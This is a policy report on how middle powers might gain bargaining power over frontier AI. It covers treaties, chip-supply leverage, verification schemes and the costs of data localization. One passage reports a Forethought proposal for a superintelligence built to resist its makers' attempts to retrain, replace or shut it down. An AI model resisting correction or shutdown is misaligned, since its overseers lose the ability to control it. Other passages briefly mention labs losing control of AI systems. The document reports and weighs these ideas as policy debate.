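Countries can pool money, purchasing and rules, much as Brookings proposes, so that AI companies face one large customer instead of many small ones. The main benefit is defensive, since a superpower finds it harder to isolate a member of a bloc. Chatham House expects small groups to coordinate more easily than the EU, and suggests groups of Nordic countries, whose cool climates suit data centers, or of Gulf states, which have cheap energy.

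Japan is an example of hedging. It takes chips from Nvidia and models from American cloud companies, uses SoftBank for telecommunications infrastructure, and pays for Japanese-language models for government work. To be able to switch suppliers, a hedging government needs procurement rules against lock-in, reserve funds and substitute suppliers lined up in advance. It also needs many skilled people to make American, European, Chinese and domestic systems work together. All three foreign suppliers may come to distrust a government that hedges, which is why Chatham House recommends hedging only to countries without an immediate security threat. Of the four strategies, hedging is the best preparation for something like the June cutoff, when a government that lost Fable could have moved its work to an older model that was still on sale.

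### Carnegie's four worlds

Which of these works best depends on how AI develops, which nobody knows. The case for bargaining power draws on an October 2026 Carnegie Endowment article by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, which reduces this uncertainty to the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", their term for how far the leading models outperform open-weight models and other cheap substitutes. Combining these two variables gives four scenarios, each with its own best strategy.

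Chokepoint World is the scenario in which progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge quantities of compute bring dramatic gains, labs learn to stop rivals from distilling their models, and American export controls keep China short of chips, so the gap between American and Chinese AI widens. Washington then has the motive and the means to keep the best systems for itself. The paper describes the June restrictions as the beginning of such a regime and says to expect harsher ones as models gain military uses. For some middle powers, the best strategy is then to hold a position in the supply chain, or some other point of interdependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

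The others are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Tiered Access describes a large premium with slower progress. The best models are worth restricting, but there is time to negotiate, so a government would try to get into a higher tier. Transform or Die describes fast progress with a small premium, where anyone can get powerful AI cheaply and the danger is that the economy reorganizes too slowly. Adopt for Advantage describes slow progress with good cheap models. Leicht and Ball's advice applies almost unchanged there, and an expensive national frontier model would be hardest to justify.

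The paper warns that the two variables are linked, because the heavy use of compute that speeds up progress can also widen the leader's advantage, and that the world may move from one quadrant to another. It still argues that leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. Such leverage is like insurance, worth having even if the worst case is unlikely. It also keeps some value if the worst case never happens. ASML would still sell its machines in a world of cheap open models, and Leicht similarly noted in 2025 that a country with stronger industry would be better off even if AI disappointed.

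This argument supports keeping a chokepoint more strongly than trying to create one. The article's example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. TSMC opened in 1987 and took decades to become indispensable, while Chokepoint World is by definition the scenario that arrives quickly. Governments would also have to guess which component will be scarce in the 2030s, a question Chatham House leaves open. Leverage also has to work when a country uses it, and the June order shut out Dutch, Japanese and South Korean users along with everyone else, even though their countries already hold chokepoints.

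### The quarrel over Europe's factories

European governments are already betting on industry, and the argument is about whose AI factories should use. On November 30, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave the Commission a non-binding blueprint for getting AI into key sectors by 2030 (The News International, *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race*, 2026). Siemens is investing heavily on the theory that European manufacturers' data gives them an edge (Forsdick, *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?*, 2026).

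Leicht's *Alliance Engine* proposes that American labs supply the models and allied manufacturers supply the data, the expertise and the plants. According to Caffarra, who quotes and summarizes the proposal, governments should push industrial companies into joint ventures with the labs, subsidize them and relax the rules on industrial data. Leicht expects the bargain to hold because each side needs the other. American companies cannot build all the data centers they want at home, and they want a share of the growth that AI brings to manufacturing. Allies would capture part of that growth and gain leverage over the American AI industry. In February 2025 he had described a looser arrangement in which Germany or Japan would run its own automated plants by "buying intelligence at cheap market prices".

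The economist Caffarra (2026), who has long experience of competition cases, argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that the joint ventures would be a trap. To be useful inside a company, a model has to take in the company's processes, trade secrets, customer contracts, prices, margins and correspondence, and it would do so on computers owned by the cloud company bundled with it. She says that gains go to the party with more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives, and that a factory rebuilt around one model has none. In her view, no contract protects the factory for long, because circumstances change and long-term contracts are almost never enforceable.

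Her evidence is the history of search engines and app stores. European businesses built on these platforms, believing the dependence was mutual. But there came to be two app stores and two million apps, and the stores' owners set the terms. The precedent is serious but imperfect, because an app developer is one of millions and easy to replace, while very few companies make the machines that Siemens makes.

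Some of the dispute is about the term "middle power". Caffarra objects to it, and the economist Beatrice Weder di Mauro (2026) finds it puzzling for Europe, whose economy is ten times the size of Canada's and comparable to those of the United States and China. But if Europe is that large, it should be able to strike a better bargain than Caffarra expects.

The disagreements of fact are more useful because evidence could settle them. According to Caffarra, Leicht holds that small specialized models do poorly on both cost and quality. Caffarra replies that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap and that European companies are adopting them widely. This dispute over the size of the frontier premium matters most, since a factory that can fall back on a good open model has the outside option that Caffarra says it would lack. The two also disagree about whether industrial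 data would stay on the factory's own machines, which engineers could check case by case. Germany may provide an early test. In October it signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on AI models for industry and robotics (Daws, 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*), and the terms of any resulting projects will show who holds the data.

The deepest disagreement is over how hard it would be for a manufacturer to leave an American lab. A manufacturer could protect itself by keeping its process data and insisting on the right to switch models, which would meet much of Caffarra's objection. But Leicht expects the bargain to hold because the two sides depend on each other, and these protections would make the lab less dependent on the manufacturer.

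## The case for using middle powers' influence to make frontier AI safer

A country that has something Washington wants must still decide what to ask for in return. Most writers who favor bargaining would ask for access to the best models. AI safety researchers and campaigners often want middle powers to use their influence on how companies develop frontier AI instead. They argue that if an American or Chinese lab loses control of a system more capable than its makers, or someone uses one to build a biological weapon, people in middle powers will be in danger whether or not their governments have secured access to the best models.

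A moderate version of this case appears in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals offering about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Astralis expects AI systems that can automate AI research within a decade, and perhaps much sooner, and thinks American or Chinese companies will almost certainly build the first ones. It still sees roles for countries such as the UK, the Netherlands, Japan, Switzerland and Singapore as chip suppliers, data center hosts, independent model testers and neutral verifiers of agreements. It gives three precedents, of which only the first imposed legal obligations. The EU passed the first binding rules aimed at frontier developers, the UK created the first AI safety institute, and Singapore brought researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on a shared list of safety research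 priorities.

### How outside pressure would change a developer's conduct

Conditions on market entry can change a product worldwide when it costs too much to make a different version for each market. Suppose a law lets a company sell a model in Europe only after testing it for severe risks and reducing them. Training a separate European version would be slow and expensive, so the company changes how it builds the model it sells everywhere. The EU AI Act is the main attempt to produce this "Brussels effect" for frontier AI. Such conditions are weakest for models that a lab keeps for its own use, because the lab doesn't sell them.

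Treaties and red lines make it easier for each developer to hold back because they also restrain its rivals. A red line is an agreed ban on a particular capability or practice, such as releasing a system that can copy itself onto other computers without permission. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how such rules change incentives. Today a lab that spends extra months on safety may fall behind one that does not. If breaking the rules left a lab worse off than following them, the careful lab would have the advantage.

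The broadest proposed red line is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The usual objection is that no state would give up its advantage. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after the statement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium.

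A treaty signed only by middle powers would restrain almost no frontier AI developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, therefore designed one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep today's AI applications. Signatories would also agree not to obstruct "Protective Actions" against a state that kept trying to build superintelligence. According to the notes to the group's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), these could include narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort.

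Refusing supplies can put pressure on governments that would not sign an agreement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Governments that wanted chips would regulate their labs, and a lab that refused oversight could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks the AI chip supply chain suits this approach better than the nuclear supply chain did. Many steps in making AI chips are each controlled by one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters restrict has between six and 59 manufacturers.

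But Belfield's scheme builds on American export controls, so Washington would help run it. Middle powers that withheld supplies to change American policy would be in a much weaker position. Even guywj, who wants them to pool their chokepoints, concedes that ASML's monopoly has yielded almost no leverage in practice.

Independent testing is far less confrontational. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Such a result can change what a developer does before release and give other governments evidence that does not come from the company selling the model. However, the institute needs developers' consent, since it tests models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. *Middle powers in AI governance* suggests related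 work that no single country now funds, such as collecting data on AI incidents, auditing systems and monitoring labs from outside.

Neutral verification is meant for a deal between the United States and China. Each would suspect the other of training in secret, and neither would want the other's inspectors in its data centers. An inspector from a country such as Switzerland or Singapore might be acceptable to both. In one technique Belfield describes, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing, so a lab could prove compliance without exposing its model.

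There is no such deal to verify yet. Catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026). But when the two met President Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to use the threat of throttling as a bargaining chip for a mutual deal. Inspectors cannot solve that problem, but they could make a deal easier to sign if both governments wanted one, and a country could develop the methods and train the staff now at modest cost.

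### The Conjecture/ControlAI plan

The most demanding proposal comes from Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group. It is meant to show how middle powers could begin if neither superpower wanted to take part, a question MIRI's treaty leaves open.

The plan rests on a strong assumption about AI progress. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper behind the proposal, treats access to AI capabilities as the overwhelmingly decisive factor in relations between states. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, the best AI also improves the fastest, so the leader's advantage grows until nobody can resist it. A middle power cannot win that race. It can make what Conjecture and ControlAI call a "Vassal's Wager", siding with a superpower and hoping that the winner respects its independence. Even then, it has to trust the winner not to lose control of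 its own AI. The two groups conclude that most middle powers would be better off preventing anyone, including their allies, from building superintelligence.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, members would show they were willing to take part without having to carry out its terms. The population threshold is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, the UK, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce about 30 percent of world output but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. They would need India, or about four countries the size of Brazil or Indonesia.

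Members would then block exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. A country that did dangerous AI research outside a verification system would face tighter controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix in advance the penalty for each breach, and all members would impose it together so that any retaliation would be spread across them. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The two groups hope that a growing coalition would eventually give the superpowers an incentive to join, because each could badly undermine the other by joining first.

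The risks for members are enormous. With the United States and China outside, import restrictions could cut off members' access to Claude, GPT and Gemini, the loss that alarmed them in June 2026, though this time they would have chosen it. They would also give up sales of chips and chipmaking machines and face retaliation from the United States, which several of them depend on for defense. The worst possible outcome is war with a nuclear power.

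Timing makes this harder. The two groups think economic pressure works best early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was near would accept almost any economic loss to get there. But that is also when the fewest governments believe the danger is real. The plan's defenders accept that it needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. They also concede that the first version did not address the possibility that Washington would get members to leave one at a time, and they suggest very heavy penalties for leaving.

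### Leicht's critique

The best-known objections come from Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, lists this critique among the three questions that research on middle powers and AI governance clusters around.

Leicht argues that outside pressure does not work. He thinks the EU's safety rules for general-purpose models are sounder than the rest of the AI Act, but expects any developer that finds them burdensome to enlist the US administration against them. He says that most of the powerful people in AI have never heard of the call for red lines at the UN, which cannot make a major power do anything. He thinks rules that work through consumer markets succeed best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle them quietly, as happened with the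 EU's data protection law, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. He calls the Conjecture/ControlAI plan "admirably honest" about what it would take to affect development from outside, but regards it as the best evidence against trying, because members would have no way to back out gradually and a strong incentive to defect.

He also thinks the effort does damage in Washington, where safety advocates must fend off the charge that they want to import European or internationalist rules. American officials, he says, now reject even treaties that might have quietly constrained the United States, because campaigners announced that they meant to constrain it from abroad.

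Many leaders in middle powers now see their past attempts to export values through legislation as a damaging mistake. Advocates who ask these governments to use scarce leverage on the world's behalf therefore lose influence over questions on which they have rare expertise, such as national AI strategy. *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers?*, by a Canadian newcomer to the field, shows why the argument for using middle powers' influence appealed to some readers. Before encountering it, the writer had seen only one effective path into AI safety, a highly competitive job at an American organization.

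Leicht's claim about Washington is informed testimony, but he does not name a bill or official that the movement lost this way. His view of leverage also needs explaining, since elsewhere he would have allies threaten to withhold chipmaking inputs to protect a joint frontier lab. He seems to think that leverage can secure a country's own AI supply but cannot slow a lab down. That position is defensible because selling a model to Japan earns an American company money, while halting its training could make it lose the race. A threat is also more believable when the country making it stands to gain.

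### What he would have them do instead

Leicht wants safety advocates to help middle powers cope with AI that they cannot stop. He expects criminals and terrorists to target rich populations whose governments have been slow to prepare. A worried American government might regulate AI models, but he thinks the EU could not and would have to pay for defenses instead. He would fund defenses against AI misuse so that they develop faster than dangerous capabilities spread, and would use Europe's rearmament to get them into budgets. Governments might resist a scheme that seemed designed to let American labs speed ahead, so he would present it as a response to a technology outside the governments' control.

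Leicht also counts economic policy as safety work. If AI displaced workers, the United States could tax its AI companies and redistribute the money, but a middle power would mostly lack that option. He worries that countries that feel threatened might start wars or cut off chip supplies in desperation, which he thinks would be economically suicidal for them. Good national strategies would make both outcomes less likely. A stronger middle power might later gain some influence over AI development.

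He does not think advocates can simply add this to what they already do, because talent and money are limited and the old campaigns damage the credibility of the new ones. But he would have some organizations continue their current work, partly so that new organizations can publicly disagree with them.

### Replies from the defenders of outside pressure

Some replies reject the choice between national interest and global safety. Oladimeji, writing about Nigeria, argues that officials who understand misuse and failures of oversight will protect their citizens better and have more to offer in international negotiations. Expertise does serve both aims, but this is much less true of leverage, because a country may be able to use it only once.

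A bolder reply is that avoiding extinction is the most basic national interest. Leicht answers that, even if this is true, nobody has had much success persuading a smaller government of it. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that states would join an alliance that required sacrifices, and lists rivals that have done so. Russia and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. But those rivals faced an enemy army, whereas governments still disagree about whether superintelligence would be a threat at all, so the precedents are mostly evidence of what might happen after a disaster.

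Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) agrees with Leicht that the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible" now, but advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis that could change this. Supporters of red lines similarly argue that agreed wording would give leaders something to use once the public was alarmed. Leicht sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate to it even then. Drafting red lines costs little, so it is worthwhile even if they have only a small chance of being useful. An embargo would cost more, so it would need a better chance of working.

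The American debate has also moved since January. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes how the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint by September after a series of incidents, but warns that competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Caution is harder to dismiss as a European import when American executives are asking for it. But the shift came from incidents and researchers' warnings, and there is no sign that pressure from foreign governments caused it.

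Leicht advises Astralis, as does Yoshua Bengio, and the two sides are closer on testing and verification than on treaties and embargoes. Leicht mainly objects to coercing the superpowers, and a middle power that acts as a tester or inspector offers them something they may want.

### What this camp thinks of sovereign AI

Leicht reports that safety advocates have mostly been hesitant to support European compute and frontier models. He would accept the objection that these projects are a poor investment, but says the advocates' real reason is that Europe might become another competitor in the AI race. The ban that MIRI and the Conjecture/ControlAI coalition want would cover a joint European lab pursuing superintelligence, but not domestic machines running permitted models. A coalition that restricted American and Chinese AI services would need many such machines.

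Forethought opposes a middle-power frontier lab because it thinks catching up would be very hard, but it wants domestic data centers for the leverage they bring. If the United States seems headed for total dominance, Forethought wants US allies to demand a slowdown and, if that fails, a superintelligence that refuses to help anyone crush another country. For this refusal to be binding, it would have to survive American attempts to retrain, replace or switch off the system, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to Americans and would be very hard to verify. Its immediate requests are milder, including that Washington disclose the written rules for how its most powerful government AI systems should behave. It also lists reasons to doubt that stronger middle powers would be good for the world, including the risk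 of more wars and more racing to build AI.

Others would build advanced AI jointly. Belfield favors an American-led project with allies, arguing that it could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could challenge the status quo by combining their resources. It says that adopting American or Chinese systems exposes them to exploitation, and that limiting adoption could leave them far behind. Anthony Aguirre co-founded both the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organizations that wants to coordinate middle powers and design a safe and open set of AI technologies, and the Future of Life Institute, which issued the call to prohibit superintelligence. Building those technologies is compatible with prohibiting superintelligence as long as the builders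 stop well short of the frontier, a condition on which Belfield and MIRI would disagree.

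## What data localization costs

Companies and their customers bear the cost of data localization through slightly more expensive software or foreign services that never launch in the country. Economists have to infer this cost, and their estimates range from almost nothing to more than 4 percent of world GDP, mostly because the laws differ in what they forbid.

### Kinds of localization

*Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD and World Trade Organization, 2025) ranks data localization laws by how strictly they keep data in the country. New Zealand, at the least strict end, lets companies keep business records abroad if they meet standards for integrity and access. Sweden requires companies to keep accounting records in the country for seven years but lets them hold and process copies elsewhere. Australia requires electronic health records to stay in the country, but patients and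 registered healthcare providers can open them from overseas. The strictest laws require both storage and processing at home and forbid transfers unless an official grants an exception. Indonesia has such a rule, as does China for "important data" held by operators of critical infrastructure.

By early 2023, 40 countries had close to a hundred localization measures in force, according to an OECD count cited by the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO, 2026). Countries adopted more than half of them after 2015. Most of the measures cover a single sector, such as banking, payments, telecommunications or public administration, and only 14 percent directly target personal data.

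Privacy laws differ from data localization laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, lets companies send personal data abroad if they meet certain conditions. Some researchers count such laws as localization because they lead companies to keep more data at home. Much of the best evidence on costs concerns privacy laws, so it applies only partly to localization.

### Where the cost comes from

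A payroll company might serve twenty countries from one large data center in Ireland. If one of those countries requires a local copy of its data, the company has to rent storage there, probably from a smaller facility that spreads its fixed costs over fewer customers. It also has to work out which records belong to that country. In a survey for the OECD/WTO study, 70 percent of companies said that separating their data by type or origin would be costly.

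A ban on transfers does more damage. The company can no longer process all its records together, so it needs a working copy of its whole system in that country, with staff to run it. If the market is small, it may leave. A bank that looks for fraud by comparing payments across borders would lose some of the data it relies on.

Localization could also attract customers if they trusted a service more for keeping their data at home. OECD/WTO attributes such gains to rules that protect data wherever it goes but finds none from localization, partly because a server's location does not determine how well its owner protects the data. Local copies might make a country safer or more vulnerable in a crisis, and the estimates below include neither effect.

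### A survey, a regression and a world model

The OECD and WTO surveyed companies online in May and June 2022 and received 85 full responses from 32 economies. On average, the companies expected a local-storage rule to raise their data management costs by 16 percent, or by about 55 percent if it also banned transfers. Nearly a third did not know. Only 15 percent saw any benefit, which they estimated at about 3 percent more sales.

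The sample is small and skewed. Japan supplied 25 of the responses, three-quarters came from larger firms, and companies that handle personal data were probably more likely to answer. The 55 percent figure also depends heavily on the study's assumption that costs would rise 500 percent for companies that said they would stop operating. About 8 percent of respondents said a ban would keep them out of some markets, which would account for roughly 40 of the 55 points. The figure does not seem to drive the study's main results, however, because the simulations use the same rise in data management costs for a full ban as for a plain storage rule.

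The study estimates the cost of blocking transfers from trade statistics. It regressed the value of countries' exports from 2014 to 2018 on the OECD's Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index, which scores barriers to digital trade, controlling for distance, language, colonial ties, trade agreements and internet access. The coefficient across all sectors is about −9. The study treats a move from ordinary privacy safeguards to case-by-case permission as a 0.04 rise in the index, which is associated with about 30 percent lower exports relative to domestic sales, because e^(−9 × 0.04) is about 0.70.

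The next step converts lost trade into a price. The formula is

extra cost = exp(−β × Δ / θ) − 1

where β is the regression coefficient for a sector, Δ is the rise in the index, and θ is the trade elasticity, which measures how sharply buyers react to higher prices. The answer is the tariff-like charge that would reduce trade by the same amount. It comes to 1.6 percent for computer equipment, 16 percent for telecommunications and 23 percent for business services.

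These estimates are less certain than they look because the regression measures the combined effect of the many barriers to digital trade in the index. The study then assigns data rules a share of that effect based on their weight in the index. If other barriers do more of the harm than their weights imply, the estimate for data rules is too high.

Finally, the study fed these costs into the WTO's Global Trade Model, which simulates global production and trade starting from 2017 data. When a cost rises in the model, companies switch suppliers, prices adjust, and some exporters stop selling abroad because only the most productive firms can afford to. The model represents trust as customers' willingness to pay. The study based the size of this effect on the questionnaire, in which companies expected privacy safeguards to add more to their sales than to their data management costs.

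### Four scenarios

In each scenario, every country adopts the same policy at once. The study adds trade costs, trust and data management costs to the model one after another, so readers can find the contribution of each by subtraction.

| Policy, adopted by every country | Trade costs (points) | Trust (points) | Data management (points) | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove existing localization rules | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.18% |
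| Require local storage in every sector, allow transfers | +0.01 | +0.13 | −0.10 | +0.04% |
| Require local storage and ban transfers in finance, IT services and telecommunications | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.02 | −0.56% |
| Require local storage and ban transfers in every sector | −2.72 | −1.81 | −0.10 | −4.63% |

Storage itself is cheap. In the worst scenario it accounts for about a tenth of a point, and the ban on transfers causes almost all the rest of the loss. A finance ministry's requirement that companies keep a local copy of their accounts for tax inspectors is therefore far less expensive than a rule that the accounts never leave the country.

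The second row shows a small gain because countries that now ban transfers would switch to a milder rule, and their gain outweighs the loss to countries that have no storage rule today. The loss from data management alone, about 0.1 percent of GDP, is a better guide for a country that would add a storage rule to an open system.

More than a third of the loss from a full ban comes from lost customer trust, which is the part most open to dispute. The model assumes that customers value rules for protecting data abroad, and that this value disappears when the data can't go abroad. But a French patient might trust a hospital more if her records could never leave France. If so, the model counts a gain in trust as a loss for some domestic customers. Even without the trust loss, the 2.7 percent loss from trade costs would make a full ban very expensive.

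The storage figure may be too low. Companies in the survey spent an average of 11 percent of their budgets on data management, so a 16 percent rise in that spending would add nearly 1.8 percent to their total costs. The model's largest increase for any sector is under 0.4 percent. The gap may exist because the respondents were mostly large companies that handle a lot of data, and so don't represent businesses such as restaurants and builders. But if their experience were typical, local storage would cost several times the model's estimate.

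The model also leaves out network effects, the advantage a service gains as more people use it, and economies of scale from pooling data. This could understate the harm from splitting up global services. It could also hide a benefit, since a protected domestic cloud company might grow large enough to compete. OECD/WTO acknowledges the gap and notes that trade models with these features are not available.

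### Numbers that disagree

The effect is tiny either way, but the study's executive summary reports that storage rules everywhere would reduce world GDP by less than 0.1 percent, while the simulation shows the 0.04 percent gain in the table. Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues (2026) showed the gain again in conference slides on their study, also titled *Economic Implications of Data Regulation*.

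By the study's estimate, world GDP would fall by 0.9 percent if every country abolished its privacy rules on data transfers, because the loss of trust would outweigh the savings. There is a larger mismatch in the loss for high-income countries, which is around 1.5 percent in the body and over 2 percent in the summary. The OECD and the WTO issued a revised version in August 2025 that still contains both figures.

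The regional losses given in the text are also inconsistent with the global one. Under a worldwide transfer ban, they range from about 6 percent of GDP in Europe to 11 percent in Southeast Asia, but the world as a whole can't lose only 4.5 percent if every region loses more than that. These problems don't change the ranking of the four policies, because the gaps between them are large, but they make the results too imprecise to quote to a decimal place. The study itself advises readers to pay more attention to how the effects travel through the economy than to any particular number.

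Many older figures should carry even less weight. *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, used the same general kind of model but did not count benefits from trust. It also came out four years before the GDPR took effect, so the rules it compared with localization no longer exist.

### A $2 trillion economy

OECD/WTO finds that data storage rules everywhere would cost high-income countries about 0.1 percent of GDP. That is $2 billion a year for a country with a GDP of $2 trillion, close to the size of Canada or South Korea. Storage rules with a ban on data transfers in finance, IT services and telecommunications would cost that country about $11 billion a year if it lost the world average share of GDP, and probably more, because high-income countries lose most in that scenario. A transfer ban in every sector would cost high-income countries about 5.3 percent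 of GDP, or $106 billion a year for the same country.

The $2 billion figure is the easiest of the three to apply to one country acting alone, because it comes mainly from that country's companies buying more expensive storage at home. The other two figures depend on what other countries do.

In the model, all countries ban data transfers at the same time. A Canadian engineering firm would find it harder to serve a client in Texas, but so would its British and Indian competitors. If only Canada had a ban, the client could hire one of them instead, so Canada's exports might fall further than the model predicts. But Canadian companies would not bear the cost of other countries' bans when they bought services from abroad. The study has no scenario that separates these two opposing effects.

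Foreign suppliers would also respond differently. If every country required local facilities, a cloud company might build separate ones everywhere, because otherwise it would have no international business. It has much less reason to build them for a single country with about 2 percent of world output. A small market that bans transfers alone could therefore lose services that a larger one would keep. This is one argument for the EU setting data rules as a bloc. Its members already have a common rule against localizing non-personal data within the EU, and the model assumes that trade between them is unaffected.

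At the charges above, a ban would hurt an economy that exports mostly business services far more than one that exports computer equipment. It would also hurt a country with open rules today far more than one that already requires permission for each transfer, where a ban would add little to existing restrictions.

### What companies did under the GDPR

Company records offer a check on these models. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR, using seven years of usage data from a large cloud provider, covering tens of thousands of firms. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than the American firms.

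The price of data would have to rise by 22 percent to produce such a change, according to the study's estimates. The increase was 28 percent for software companies and 15 percent for manufacturers, and it was smaller for large companies. Data made up less than a quarter of what firms spent on processing information, with computing taking the rest, so the 22 percent increase raised the cost of processing information by 3.9 percent. Because information was itself a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

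Across the industries in the study, the cost totaled €18.1 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of the EU's GDP. The same share of the $2 trillion economy would again be about $2 billion. The agreement with the OECD/WTO storage figure is encouraging but partly a coincidence, since the GDPR imposes many duties unrelated to location. In both results, a sizable rise in the cost of data leads to a small rise in the cost of everything else.

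The study leaves out multinational companies to make a clean comparison, but a localization law would hurt them most. A Danish chain with shops only in Denmark can easily keep its records there, while a Danish shipping company with offices in forty countries cannot. The estimate also leaves out the effects on innovation and the value of the privacy that people gained, and it is weak evidence about the effects of a strict transfer ban.

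### Do the data centers come home?

Governments sometimes defend localization as industrial policy, arguing that keeping data at home will attract data centers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested this on 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They had a language model grade each country's privacy law by how hard it makes sending personal data abroad. Canada and India scored near the permissive end, Japan in the middle, the EU and the UK as stricter, and China as the strictest. They then compared data center openings before and after 71 countries adopted rules at least as strict as the GDPR.

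Across all countries, data center openings rose by about 0.7 a year, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In countries whose industries sell mainly to consumers, and so handle more personal data, openings rose by about 1.3 a year, or one-third. Openings also rose in richer countries, though the evidence is weaker. Cryptocurrency-mining sites, which privacy law does not cover, showed no increase, so a general drive to attract data centers probably does not explain the result.

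Stricter rules may well bring some investment to most middle powers, but that doesn't make the rules profitable. Companies may be moving work to a more expensive place, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta show with a model that total demand for computing can fall even as domestic investment rises. Their data count sites, so a small server hall counts as much as a huge one. They find that site openings rise more where electricity is cheap, which suggests that localization works better as industrial policy in Canada than in Japan or Germany.

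### AI

There seems to be no published estimate of how much localization adds to the cost of training AI models or running them in the cloud. The OECD/WTO model starts from 2017, its trade regression ends in 2018, and the cloud data used by Demirer and colleagues end in 2021, all before ChatGPT appeared. The closest evidence is a 2023 paper by Sun and Trefler, which OECD/WTO cites. It found that adopting AI multiplied the number of a digital service's foreign users by ten, but the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows.

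AI may raise the cost of data localization. A hospital that sends a patient's scan to a model in another country is transferring data abroad. A law that only requires a local copy would allow this, but a transfer ban would limit the hospital to models run in its own country, which is the loss that Leicht and Ball warn about.

The cost of data localization depends on whether the law covers only where data is stored or also where it is processed, as OpenAI's products show. OpenAI introduced storage in Europe in February 2025, and by October it had extended the option to the UK, Japan, Canada, South Korea, India and several other countries for eligible business customers, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). But the option applied to stored data, such as conversations and uploaded files. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported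 that OpenAI then guaranteed local inference only in the United States, although OpenAI's own page said developers could choose to process data in Europe for some services. A Japanese company under a storage rule could therefore keep using ChatGPT at little extra cost, while one required to process its data in Japan might have had to give it up.

AI could also make information processing a larger share of what companies spend. If a manufacturer spends 2 percent of its budget on processing information, a 3.9 percent rise in that cost adds less than 0.1 percent to its total costs. If AI took that share to 25 percent, the same rise would add about 1 percent, not counting losses from any AI models the manufacturer could no longer use.

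### Evidence that would narrow the range

Cloud companies' price lists could provide an easy, direct estimate. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in versions that process data globally, only within the EU or the United States, or only within one of up to 27 local regions, according to its *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*. The price difference for the same model would show what a customer pays for location alone. This would be a lower bound on the cost of localization, because it leaves out what customers lose when a model isn't offered in their region. Recording how many months each new model takes to become available for local processing in each country would help fill that gap.

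Usage records would provide more evidence about the rest of the economy. Researchers could repeat the GDPR study in a country with a true localization law and include multinationals this time. A law covering only one sector, such as payments, would be especially useful to study because researchers could compare that sector with the others.

Trust is the hardest part to measure. Andrenelli and colleagues call their treatment of it "a first stab" that needs better measures. Asking companies what their customers might think is a weak method when some suppliers already sell the same service with and without a guarantee of local storage. Those suppliers' sales would be much better evidence of the guarantee's value, because they show how many customers choose it, and how much extra they pay, when the law does not require it.

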